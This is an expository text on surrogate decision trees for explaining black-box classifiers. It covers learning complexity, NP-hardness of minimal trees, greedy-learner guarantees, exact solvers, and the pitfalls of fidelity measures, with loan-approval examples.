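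Building the tree also takes polynomial time with ID3's original outer loop, which starts from a random subset of D and adds misclassified inputs, as long as the subset may grow to include all of D. Each unsuccessful round adds at least one input, so there are at most m rounds, and with Boolean features each takes at most n²m readings. Quinlan credits O'Keefe with noticing that the loop might never arrive at a final tree if the subset can't grow that far. In Quinlan's experience, the loop usually found a correct tree faster than a single pass over the whole dataset, and the time never grew exponentially.

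### Numerical features

A path can test the same numeric feature more than once. For example, it can test whether income is above 21.5, then above 40, then above 33. An input may then pass through more than n tests, so the argument for n²m fails. The limit of m − 1 tests still holds, because its proof only requires useful tests, but now all m − 1 tests can lie on one path.

A single feature is enough to produce such a tree. Suppose D contains eight applicants with incomes of 10, 20, …, 80, and f alternately approves and rejects them as income rises. At the root, a threshold in the middle puts two approvals and two rejections on each side and gains nothing. A threshold that separates three applicants from five gains 0.049 bits. The learner instead cuts off only the first or the last applicant, which gains 0.138 bits. The other seven still alternate, and the best threshold again cuts off one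 applicant at an end. The result is a chain of seven tests. The same seven thresholds, with the middle one at the root, could form a tree only three levels deep.

The shape of the tree affects how long it takes to build because the learner processes every input that reaches each node. In the chain, the nodes hold 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 inputs, or 35 in total. In the balanced tree, the nodes on each of the three levels hold 8 inputs between them, or 24 in total.

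The cost at a single node depends on how the learner compares thresholds. A node with k inputs has up to k − 1 thresholds per feature, and counting the classes afresh for each would take about k² steps. Sorting makes this unnecessary. Take the four incomes from the previous section, where f rejects 12 and 18 and approves 25 and 40. The learner sorts them and starts with all four on the right of the threshold. Moving the threshold to 15 transfers one rejection to the left, moving it to 21.5 transfers another, and moving it to 32.5 transfers an approval. Each move changes only a few counts, from which the learner can compute the gain. The scan takes about k steps, so most of the work lies in the sorting, which takes on the order of k log k steps per feature. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

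Adding this up over the tree gives the total cost for two extreme shapes.

*Balanced tree.* Every test halves its inputs. Level j, counting the root as level 0, has 2ʲ nodes with m/2ʲ inputs each. Sorting one feature at all of these nodes takes about m · log(m/2ʲ) = m(log m − j) steps. Over all levels, this comes to

m · (log m + (log m − 1) + … + 1) = m · log m · (log m + 1)/2

and for n features the cost is O(nm log² m).

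*Chain.* Every test splits off one input, so the nodes hold m, m − 1, …, 2 inputs. The sorting for one feature takes about

m log m + (m − 1) log(m − 1) + … + 2 log 2 ≤ log m · m(m + 1)/2

steps, and for n features the cost is O(nm² log m).

With 1,024 inputs, the sums are about 56,000 steps per feature for the balanced tree and 4.9 million for the chain. *Understanding Random Forests* proves both limits, and *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) gives the same limits for the trees in a random forest. Both running times are polynomial, but building a chain on a large dataset can still be too slow in practice.

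*Understanding Random Forests* also works out an average case, in which every possible division of a node's inputs into two groups of given sizes is equally likely. The cost again grows like nm log² m, so chains should be rare. The main exception is end-cut preference, the tendency of entropy and Gini impurity to favour very lopsided tests when no feature predicts the class well. The alternating incomes are an extreme example. A surrogate tree is most likely to have such tests in parts of the feature space where f's outputs follow no pattern that single thresholds can capture.

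The learner can also avoid sorting at every node by sorting each feature once at the start and preserving the order when it divides the inputs. After the first sort, the work at a node is proportional to n times the number of inputs there, so the total falls to O(nm log m) for a balanced tree and O(nm²) for a chain. Martin and Hirschberg consider a less efficient approach, which turns every possible threshold into a separate yes-or-no feature. A numerical feature can have up to m − 1 thresholds, so n of them can become nearly nm yes-or-no features, and the limit for yes-or-no features rises to O(n²m³).

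### The cost of running the black box

All these counts leave out the time needed to run f on the m inputs and fill in the table. If one run takes time t, the whole procedure takes mt plus the time to build the tree, so it is polynomial only if t is. Amgoud and colleagues state this condition explicitly for another of their explainers.

If the model is large, running it can easily take longer than building the tree. Suppose f takes a tenth of a second per input and D has 10,000 inputs with 50 Boolean features. Labelling the inputs one after another takes about 17 minutes. The learner then makes at most 25 million readings, which take a quarter of a second at 100 million readings per second. Running f on many inputs at once would therefore shorten the total time noticeably, but a faster learner would not. In the integer-optimisation example from the previous section, labelling one input can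 require solving two optimisation problems, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

Labels that are slow to produce may arrive one at a time, and an auditor may want an updated tree after each one. Utgoff compared two ways to do this. Rebuilding the tree every time takes at most n(n + 1)/2 · m(m + 1)/2 readings in total, which is 216 for the loan data instead of 48. Utgoff's algorithm, ID5R, keeps the class counts at every node and rearranges the existing tree when a different feature becomes the best choice. It produces the same tree as ID3 if both break ties the same way. In the worst case, though, a rearrangement can affect every node of a full tree, and Utgoff's upper limit for Boolean features is on the order of mn · 2ⁿ. Rebuilding is the safer choice when there are many features and few inputs.

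### Polynomial in the dataset, exponential in the features

A polynomial-time learner may produce a large tree. With m = 10,000, Proposition 4 allows up to 9,999 tests, far more than anyone would read. Finding the smallest tree that agrees with f on D is NP-hard, as the next section explains. The tree may also disagree with f on inputs outside D, where its class depends on how the learner divided up D.

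The limits also take m as given. To be certain that the tree agrees with f everywhere, D would have to contain the whole feature space, which for n Boolean features means m = 2ⁿ. The learner's running time would still be polynomial in m, but it would be exponential in n. The table shows the consequences if f can process a thousand inputs per second.

| Boolean features (n) | Possible inputs (2ⁿ) | Time to run f on all of them | Limit on readings (n²m) |
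|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 102,400 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes | 419 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 12 days | 966 billion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 1.8 quadrillion |

Choosing inputs more cleverly cannot get around this if f is a true black box. Suppose an auditor has run f on every possible input except one and got "reject" each time. These results fit both a function that always rejects and one that approves only the remaining input. To tell them apart, the auditor has to run f on that input too, so proving that f never approves anyone takes all 2ⁿ runs. Amgoud and colleagues likewise conclude that finding explanations that are valid for a black box over the whole feature space takes exponential time. They therefore explain the surrogate tree over the whole space, which they can do in polynomial time because they can read the tree.

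## Why finding the smallest tree is hard

Someone who asks for a surrogate tree may want one of three things. The first is any tree that agrees with f on D, which an ID3-style learner can build in polynomial time with at most m − 1 tests. The second is the smallest such tree, which is easier to read, but there is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it. The third, which an auditor usually wants, is a small tree that also agrees with f on new inputs. Whether such a tree can be learned depends on how the inputs are distributed and whether the learner may query f.

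Most of this evidence consists of proofs of NP-hardness. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a tree with at most s tests that fits D?" is such a problem, because an algorithm can run a proposed tree on D and count its tests. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. One problem in NP is SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one gives a reduction, which is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer.

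### The smallest tree that fits the dataset

Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, studied trees that identify an unknown object by yes-or-no tests. This corresponds to giving every input in D its own class. Every tree of two-way tests without useless tests then has exactly m leaves and m − 1 tests, so all such trees are the same size. They instead minimised the total number of tests that the m objects pass through.

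A post titled *Decision Tree*, on a blog about NP-complete problems, describes their reduction. It starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether one can pick triples from a given list so that each element of a set is in exactly one of them. If the elements are 1 to 6, the reduction adds three extra objects, 7, 8 and 9. A tree must tell the nine objects apart by testing whether an object is in a particular triple on the list or whether it is a particular one of the nine. If the list contains {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the tree can test one triple on all nine objects and the other on the remaining six. This leaves three groups of three, which take five tests each to separate, so the total over all nine objects is 9 + 6 + 15 = 30 tests. If there is no exact cover, every tree needs more than 30. An algorithm that always found the tree with the smallest total would therefore solve exact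 cover, which is NP-hard.

A surrogate tree usually has only two or a few classes, and in that case the number of tests does vary. In *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers*, Gahlawat and Zehavi (2025) give a short reduction for this case, which they credit to Ordyniak and Szeider. Suppose another bank's black box f rejects anyone with an unpaid debt (p) or a past bankruptcy (q) and approves everyone else. D also records whether the applicant has moved recently (g) and whether they are self-employed (h), both of which f ignores.

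| p | q | g | h | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | reject |

A tree that tests p and then q fits all seven rows, but ID3 builds one with three tests. At the root, the information gain is 0.198 bits for g, 0.128 each for p and q, and 0.076 for h, so ID3 tests g first. This isolates four rejections, but ID3 still has to test p and q afterwards. The resulting tree also rejects anyone who has moved recently, including applicants with a clean record, whom f approves.

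Each rejected row can be read as a set, namely the features that equal 1 in it: {p}, {p, g}, {p, g, h} and so on. A hitting set is a collection of features that includes at least one member of every such set, and here {p, q} is the smallest. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, and it amounts to the same thing as finding a smallest tree for a table of this form:

1. Given a hitting set with k features, test them one after another. Reject as soon as one equals 1, and approve if all equal 0. This tree has k tests and fits D.
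2. Given any tree that fits D, follow the approved applicant, whose features are all 0, to its leaf. Every rejected applicant must leave that path somewhere, and can do so only at a feature that equals 1 for that applicant. The features on the path therefore form a hitting set, and there are at most as many of them as there are tests in the tree.

The reduction works only if the tree must classify every row correctly. As Gahlawat and Zehavi observe, permitting a single error makes such tables trivial, because a tree with no tests, which rejects everyone, gets only one row wrong. But permitting errors does not make the problem easy in general. In *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025) prove that if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can find a tree with at most s tests and at most t errors in time N^o(s),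 where N is the size of the input. The hypothesis is a stronger version of the belief that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds even if all features are Boolean and any two inputs of different classes differ in at most two features.

So the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of tests, much as it does when trying every tree. With fifty Boolean features, there are about 13 billion trees with five tests, which a computer can check, but about 1.6 × 10²¹ with ten.

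### Whether queries help

So far, the learner has had only the rows of D, but a person with access to f can also query it. In the example above, four queries, each with a single feature set to 1, would show that p and q lead to rejection and that g and h do not. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) explain in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that all the older hardness proofs for learning from random examples fail when the learner can query f. Those proofs build f from the solution to the hard problem, so the learner can recover that solution through queries.

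Koch and colleagues proved that the task is NP-hard even with queries. In their setting, f has n Boolean features, and some tree with s leaves computes f exactly, where s is at most proportional to n. (From here on, s counts leaves, which number one more than the tests when every test is two-way.) The learner may query f on any input and also receives random examples from some distribution, labelled by f. With high probability, it must produce a tree with at most s leaves that disagrees with f on at most a fixed share ε > 0 of that distribution. If an algorithm could do this in polynomial time for every such f and every distribution, SAT would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

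Their reduction starts from a graph, a set of points some of which are joined by edges. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest is NP-hard. The function f has one feature for each point and approves the inputs in which exactly two features equal 1 and an edge joins those two points. Anyone who knows the edges can compute f, so querying it adds no information about the smallest cover. In a tree that computes f, the all-zero input follows a path to a leaf that rejects. If the tests on that path included neither end of some edge, the input with 1s only at those two ends would reach the same leaf and be wrongly rejected. The points tested on the path therefore form a vertex cover. Each edge also needs its own approving leaf, so for a graph with e edges whose smallest cover has k points, the tree has at least k + e leaves.

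There is always a tree with at most k + e + en leaves, but en is so large that the size of the smallest tree is a poor guide to k. Koch and colleagues therefore enlarge f so that k + e is multiplied by a large factor and en is not. The number of leaves then determines k closely enough to answer an NP-hard question about the graph.

This covers only trees that match f everywhere. To deal with trees that make errors, Koch and colleagues find a small set of inputs on which any tree that agrees with f must be large, then construct a distribution that puts enough weight on those inputs. Looking inside the black box doesn't remove the hardness, which remains even if the learner receives a full description of f and of the distribution, and even if that description is itself a decision tree.

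A tree twice as large as necessary might still be readable, and the 2023 theorem leaves open whether such a tree can be found quickly. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) extends the hardness result to every constant factor. The setting is the same, with queries, random examples and an arbitrary distribution, but the learner may now return a tree with C·s leaves. For every C above 1, there is a positive ε for which the task is still NP-hard; a polynomial-time algorithm would again solve SAT in randomised polynomial time. Because ε depends on C, the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that doubles the size and has an error rate above the ε for C = 2.

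The proof first shows that it is hard to distinguish functions that have a tree with s leaves from functions that need (1 + δ)s leaves, where δ is small. It then combines r separate copies of the function with XOR, which raises the ratio between the two sizes from 1 + δ to (1 + δ)^r. If δ were 0.01, seventy copies would raise the ratio to about two. The reduction takes time n^O(r), so it is polynomial for any fixed r.

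### XOR hidden among many features

These theorems concern worst-case functions and distributions, but a greedy learner can also fail on a function that is easy to describe. Suppose f has n Boolean features and approves when exactly one of two of them, x and y, equals 1. A tree with four leaves computes f. But if D contains the whole feature space, every feature has zero gain at the root, and the same holds on every branch until the learner happens to test x or y. Blanc and colleagues point out in their work on higher-order splitting that a greedy learner may build a complete tree with on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing.

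If there are twenty features and the learner breaks ties in the worst possible way, it tests the eighteen irrelevant features on every path before it tests x and y. The tree then has 1,048,576 leaves, although four would be enough.

This is consistent with the polynomial running time, because the tree grows this large only when D contains all 2²⁰ inputs. The tree then has 2²⁰ − 1 tests, which equals the bound of m − 1.

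A smaller D keeps the tree small but lowers its fidelity. Suppose D holds 1,000 random inputs with 1,000 features. The gains are no longer exactly zero, but they differ only by chance, so x and y are no more likely to be chosen for a split than any other feature. If a path tests about ten features before all inputs in its leaf have the same class, the chance that x or y is among them is about 2%. The tree therefore fits D perfectly but is little better than a coin toss on new inputs.

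Queries solve this particular problem easily. A learner can run f on any input, then change one feature at a time and run f again. The class changes only when x or y is changed, so n + 1 runs are enough to find them. A feature's influence is the probability that changing it changes the class of a random input. Here x and y have influence 1 and all other features have influence 0. A learner that splits on the most influential feature builds the tree with four leaves.

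### Guarantees for greedy learners

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, bounded the size of the trees that such an influence-based learner builds when all inputs are equally likely. If some tree with s leaves computes f, the learner reaches an error of at most ε with at most s^O(log(s/ε)·log(1/ε)) leaves. For some functions, it needs nearly s^(log s). Such bounds are called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as fast as a logarithm or a power of a logarithm. The upper bound does not extend to zero error, because some functions have a tree of about n leaves while the learner's exact tree is exponentially large in n.

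ID3 and similar algorithms use information gain or Gini impurity instead of influence, but all three measures give the same ranking of Boolean features when the function is monotone and all inputs are equally likely. A function is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. Unlike XOR, the loan black box from the earlier sections is monotone, since nobody loses a loan by gaining an income, collateral or a guarantor.

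In 2004, Fiat and Pechyony proved that greedy learners build the smallest possible tree if f adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. The loan black box is of this type because it approves exactly when 2a + b + c exceeds 2.5, so no exact tree for it has fewer than three tests. Fiat and Pechyony also conjectured that greedy trees are close to minimal for every monotone function. In 2009, Lee proposed a weaker version that allows a small error and a size polynomial in s.

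Blanc and colleagues disproved both conjectures in the 2019 paper. They constructed monotone functions with a tree of s leaves for which every learner based on an impurity function, including ID3, C4.5 and CART, needs at least about s^((log s)^¼) leaves to get below a given error. Matching a monotone function on every input can again take exponentially many leaves, but s^O(√(log s)/ε) leaves are always enough for an error of ε. Ignoring the constants and ε, this bound is 256 leaves for s = 16, compared with 65,536 if the exponent were log s.

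Black boxes are seldom equivalent to a small tree, and a user may accept the best approximation with s leaves. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) proves that, for every monotone f and every common impurity function, if the best tree with s leaves has error opt, a greedy tree with about s^(log s/ε²) leaves has error at most opt + ε. The learner can estimate the gains from random examples, so it needs no queries.

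A lower bound in the same paper shows that the exponent can't be improved much. Some monotone functions have a tree with s leaves that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, but a greedy learner must grow nearly s^(log s) leaves to get its error down to 49%. So even if f is monotone and a greedy surrogate fits it badly, f may still have a good small tree.

### Learning a small tree that holds on new inputs

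The oldest general algorithm for learning small trees, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, is still the fastest known for arbitrary distributions. It uses only random examples and takes n^O(log s) time if some tree with s leaves computes f. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exhaustive search over trees of small rank, a measure of how bushy a tree is. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two branches have equal rank, the node's rank is one higher; otherwise it is the higher of the two. A chain of tests has rank 1 however long it is, and a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

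Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm runs in n^O(log s) time. For n = 50 features and s = 16 leaves, n^(log s) is 6.25 million, ignoring constants. But the trees it produces can also have n^O(log s) leaves, far too many to read. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed finding smaller trees as an open problem, and according to Koch and colleagues' 2024 paper, nobody had improved on their algorithm in this respect since. The simplest algorithm that limits the tree to s leaves draws a sample and uses dynamic programming to find a tree of that size that fits it. This takes 2^O(n) time, and for 50 features 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

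Much better results are possible if all inputs are equally likely. Mehta and Raghavan showed that a tree no larger than the smallest exact one can then approximate f to any desired accuracy, and that it can be found in quasi-polynomial time. In 2022, Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan published an algorithm that queries f and takes almost polynomial time, poly(n)·s^O(log log s). The NP-hardness theorems of Koch and colleagues don't apply here, because they allow a specially constructed distribution.

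Real inputs are rarely uniform. Moakhar and colleagues relax the assumption of uniformity by letting each feature have its own probability of being 1, independently of the others (a product distribution). Their learner splits on the most influential feature and uses both queries and random examples. If some tree with maximum depth d and average depth Δ computes f, the learner's tree has at most about exp(Δ·d·log(e/ε)) leaves, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the smallest tree is complete, so that d = Δ = log s, this bound becomes s^O(log s·log(e/ε)).

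These bounds describe how size grows, but they can be very loose for a particular tree. The loan tree has d = 3 and, if all applicants are equally likely, Δ = 1.75. For an error of 10%, the more precise form of the bound allows about two million leaves, even though there are only eight possible inputs. Independence is also a strong assumption, since people with high incomes are more likely to have collateral.

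A learner that has only random examples probably can't do much better than Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm when the distribution is arbitrary. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) derives this from a standard cryptographic assumption about the learning-with-errors problem (LWE). In LWE, the task is to tell random linear equations about a secret list of numbers, each with a small error, from purely random numbers. Many encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of this task. If solving LWE takes exponential time, no algorithm can learn trees with up to n leaves in n^o(log n/(log log n)²) time. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes n^O(log n) time, which is close to this bound.

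Vardi's result applies even if the learner may return any classifier, not just a tree, and the classifier only has to be slightly better than guessing. Queries make a real difference because, according to Koch and colleagues' 2023 paper, a polynomial-time algorithm from 1993 uses them to learn any function that has a small tree. That algorithm returns a logical formula with three layers, so the difficulty with queries lies in expressing the learned function as a small tree.

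| Result | Access to f | Distribution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989 | examples | any | up to n^O(log s) leaves in n^O(log s) time |
| Blanc and colleagues, 2019 | queries | uniform | influence-based tree of quasi-polynomial size |
| Blanc and colleagues, 2020 | examples | product | greedy tree of quasi-polynomial size for monotone f |
| Koch and colleagues, 2023 | queries and examples | any | NP-hard with s leaves |
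| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | queries and examples | any | NP-hard with C·s leaves |
| Moakhar and colleagues, 2026 | queries and examples | product | influence-based tree, size bounded by depth |
| Vardi, 2026 | examples | any | no polynomial-time learner if LWE is hard |

### What exact solvers do

Although the problem is NP-hard, some programs can find provably optimal trees for many real datasets. They usually minimise the number of errors while limiting the tree's depth or penalising each leaf. Vidal and Ferry sort these programs into two families. Programs in the first express the whole tree as a system of equations and logical conditions and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Programs in the second combine dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer, with branch and bound, which abandons any choice that can't beat the best tree found so far.

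Suppose the user wants the best loan tree with at most two tests on any path. With income at the root, the branch a = 0 has no errors, and one more test on the branch a = 1 leaves one error. The solver then tries collateral at the root. The branch b = 0 holds one approval and three rejections, and no single test classifies all four correctly, so this tree would have at least one error too. The solver can therefore drop collateral without looking at the branch b = 1, because it can't improve on the first tree. The same reasoning rules out the guarantor, so one error is the minimum. Storing the answers for branches already solved helps because "income but no collateral" describes the same applicants whichever feature is tested first.

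For this second family, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of features and how many values each can take. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that if the search is interrupted, the unfinished tree may be worse than a greedy one. Some newer solvers therefore begin with the greedy tree and improve it for as long as time allows. Vidal and Ferry describe a program called SPLIT, which uses exact search near the root and greedy splits near the leaves. It produces almost optimal trees much faster than a full search.

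It is not entirely clear how much optimal trees improve on those built by a greedy learner. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data. Harviainen and colleagues searched for the best possible change to a single test in trees built by standard heuristics, and found that it usually reduced the number of errors only a little.

An optimal tree is not necessarily a small one either. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* gives average tree sizes for the exact solver DL8.5 and for CART, with the settings of each method tuned separately:

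| Dataset | DL8.5 | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 24.0 | 165.6 |
| Banknote authentication | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Titanic | 28.2 | 21.6 |
| Raisins | 29.4 | 3.0 |
| Rice | 30.2 | 3.0 |
| Echocardiogram | 30.0 | 36.2 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 29.4 | 3.0 |

CART's trees are smaller than DL8.5's on four of the seven datasets. DL8.5 minimizes training errors within a depth limit, so it adds a test even if that test corrects only one training case. Someone who wants a small surrogate has to optimize for size explicitly, for example by adding a penalty for each leaf. These comparisons used true labels, not the outputs of a black box.

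### Trees that match an ensemble everywhere

If the model to be explained is made of trees, such as a random forest, one can construct a single tree that agrees with it on every possible input. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives a method for constructing such a tree with the fewest leaves or the least depth possible. The method uses the thresholds in the forest's trees, so it does not treat the forest as a black box. These thresholds divide the feature space into boxes, and the forest gives the same class to every input within a box.

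The algorithm applies dynamic programming to regions made up of neighbouring boxes. If every box in a region has the same class, the region becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the best threshold to split it. Ten features with five thresholds each give about 60 million boxes and 1.7 × 10¹³ regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree is equivalent to the forest.

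They tested the method on six datasets, with forests of ten trees that were at most three levels deep.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an equivalent tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
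| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 21.5 |

The smallest equivalent tree has fewer leaves than the forest on three datasets, but almost fifteen times as many on the breast cancer dataset. The difference can be far larger, because some ensembles are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives an upper bound of 8¹⁰ − 1 tests, about a billion, for a single tree that replaces ten trees of seven tests each.

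For the last column, Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training case on one of its sides. They started from the trees with the least depth, so the pruned HTRU2 trees are larger than the minimum. The pruned trees still give the forest's answer for every training case, but may not for other inputs. Most of the leaves in the large trees thus copied the forest's behaviour where there were no data, including for impossible combinations such as a pregnant man. Pruning barely changed the accuracy on new cases, which fell from 95.3% to 94.6% on breast cancer and stayed within half a point on the other datasets.

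Vidal and colleagues also tried a greedy version, which picks each split by information gain on 1,000 random boxes and uses a solver only to confirm that a region has a single class. It took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds for the exact search for the fewest leaves, and its trees had 20% more leaves. On the breast cancer data, the greedy version took about one second and the exact search about 23 minutes. Both versions match the forest everywhere, so the only benefit of the longer search is a smaller tree.

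An existing surrogate tree can also be shrunk without changing any of its predictions. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, turn each leaf into one row of a new dataset, with the values of untested features marked as unknown. An exact solver then looks for the smallest tree that gives every row its original class, whatever the unknown values are. The XOR tree from an earlier section has seven tests because it tests the irrelevant feature z first, and this method would reduce it to three.

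Finding this smallest form is NP-hard too, but surrogate trees are often small enough to make it feasible. McTavish and colleagues removed more than 15% of the leaves from many ensembles of shallow trees without changing any prediction or probability. Checking that two trees are equivalent takes only polynomial time, so a user can easily confirm that the smaller surrogate is exactly as faithful as the original.

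## What fidelity measures

The trees that Vidal and colleagues built from random forests agree with the forest on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% whichever inputs one counts. For almost any other surrogate, the figure depends on the inputs. The definition therefore needs a distribution P, which gives the probability of each input:

Fid_P(T, f) = Prob[T(x) = f(x)], for a random input x from P

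Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues call this quantity probabilistic fidelity in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024). It equals the share of matches in a fixed set of examples when P picks every member of the set with equal probability.

Fidelity on D uses the training inputs. It can always reach 100% if f is deterministic and the learner keeps splitting, so it mostly shows how long the learner kept splitting. Held-out fidelity uses inputs from the same source as D that were not used in training. Fidelity over the whole feature space usually gives all possible inputs equal weight. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) approximates it for a toy problem with two numerical features by running both models on a grid of points, but advises against doing so in general.

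### Perfect on D and wrong everywhere else

An example from Amgoud and colleagues shows how much these values can differ. The black box is XOR, which approves when exactly one of x and y is 1, and D contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1). Since x is 0 in both rows, testing it yields no information gain. Testing y yields one bit, so an ID3-style learner builds a tree that tests only y.

| x | y | In D? | Output of f | Output of T |
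|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | yes | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | no | approve | **reject** |
| 1 | 1 | no | reject | **approve** |

The tree's fidelity is 100% on D, 50% over the feature space and 0% on the inputs outside D. If a share w of the inputs in P have x = 0, the fidelity on P is w, so the score can be anything from 0 to 100% depending on the choice of P. Held-out inputs do not reveal the tree's disagreement with the classifier if they come from the same source as D and that source only produces x = 0.

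Four functions match f on these two rows, because each of the other two inputs can have either class. Their fidelities over the feature space are 50%, 75%, 75% and 100%, and the learner picks the least faithful one because that function needs the fewest tests. Amgoud and colleagues describe the choice of surrogate as essentially arbitrary when the data do not determine it. They also point out that "y = 0" guarantees rejection within D but not in the whole feature space. Adding (1, 0) to D would be enough to show this.

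### Estimating fidelity with fresh queries

To estimate fidelity, an auditor draws N inputs independently from P once the tree is finished, runs f and T on each, and takes the share of matches. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that this estimate is off by ε or more:

Prob[|estimate − Fid_P(T, f)| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

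N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.02 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so N is 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 inputs. If f takes a tenth of a second per input, the test takes less than eight minutes. A margin of 0.01 needs four times as many inputs, about 18,400, but 99% confidence at the original margin needs only about 6,600.

The formula does not depend on the number of features or the size of the tree. Proving that T and f agree everywhere takes 2ⁿ runs for n Boolean features, while the estimate takes far fewer because it allows for undetected mismatches. Even if the two models agree on all 4,600 inputs, the auditor can be only 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one input in 1,500.

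Fidelity has to be measured on inputs that were not used to choose the tree. If someone scores a hundred trees on the same 4,600 inputs and keeps the best one, its score is probably too high, because it may have scored highest partly by chance. Dividing δ by 100 accounts for this and raises N to about 10,400.

The result also holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. In the XOR example, a source that always produces x = 0 will give 4,600 matches out of 4,600, which correctly measures fidelity on that source but not on any other.

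Sampling can also easily produce inputs that cannot exist. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to five numerical features of people in a census dataset. About 73% of the resulting inputs broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or capital loss. If both values start at zero, independent noise makes each one negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three-quarters of the time. A fidelity score on these inputs would mainly measure how often the surrogate agrees with the black box about people who cannot exist.

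### What a single percentage hides

Suppose f approves 50 of 1,000 loan applications. A tree with no tests that rejects everyone agrees with f 95% of the time. Compare it with a tree that approves 40 of those 50 applications, plus 30 that f rejects:

| Measure | Tree that rejects everyone | Tree that finds 40 of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 96% |
| Agreement where f approves | 0% | 80% |
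| Agreement where f rejects | 100% | 96.8% |
| F1 for approvals | 0 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.65 |

A tree that is useless as an explanation and one that has learned a good deal about f differ in fidelity by only one percentage point. Poyiadzi and colleagues report agreement separately for each class, which makes the difference between the trees obvious.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) measures fidelity by F1 on held-out inputs, using f's outputs as the labels. F1 is twice the number of cases that both models approve, divided by the sum of f's approvals and T's approvals, which here gives 80/120. It ignores the cases that both models reject, and it depends on which class is counted. If rejections are counted instead, the tree that rejects everyone has an F1 of 0.97.

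*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) suggests Cohen's kappa for comparing a set of rules with a black box. Kappa treats the classes symmetrically and subtracts the agreement expected by chance if f and T kept their approval rates but their decisions were independent. The better tree approves 7% of applications and f approves 5%, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.07 + 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) = 0.65.

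Burger proposes comparing the surrogate with an explicit reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − (disagreement between T and f) / (disagreement between r and f)

Burger measures disagreement by squared differences in probability, but the formula also works with counts of mismatches. If the reference is the tree that rejects everyone, the better tree has a skill of only 1 − 40/50 = 0.2, despite its 96% fidelity.

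Overall fidelity is the average of the fidelity in each group, weighted by group size, so a small group hardly affects it. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the black box f approves 60% of A but only 40% of B. A surrogate tree matches f on every applicant in A. In B, it approves everyone f approves plus another 20% of the group, so it approves 60% of each group. Its fidelity is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%, but an auditor who looked only at the tree would conclude that f approves both groups at the same rate.

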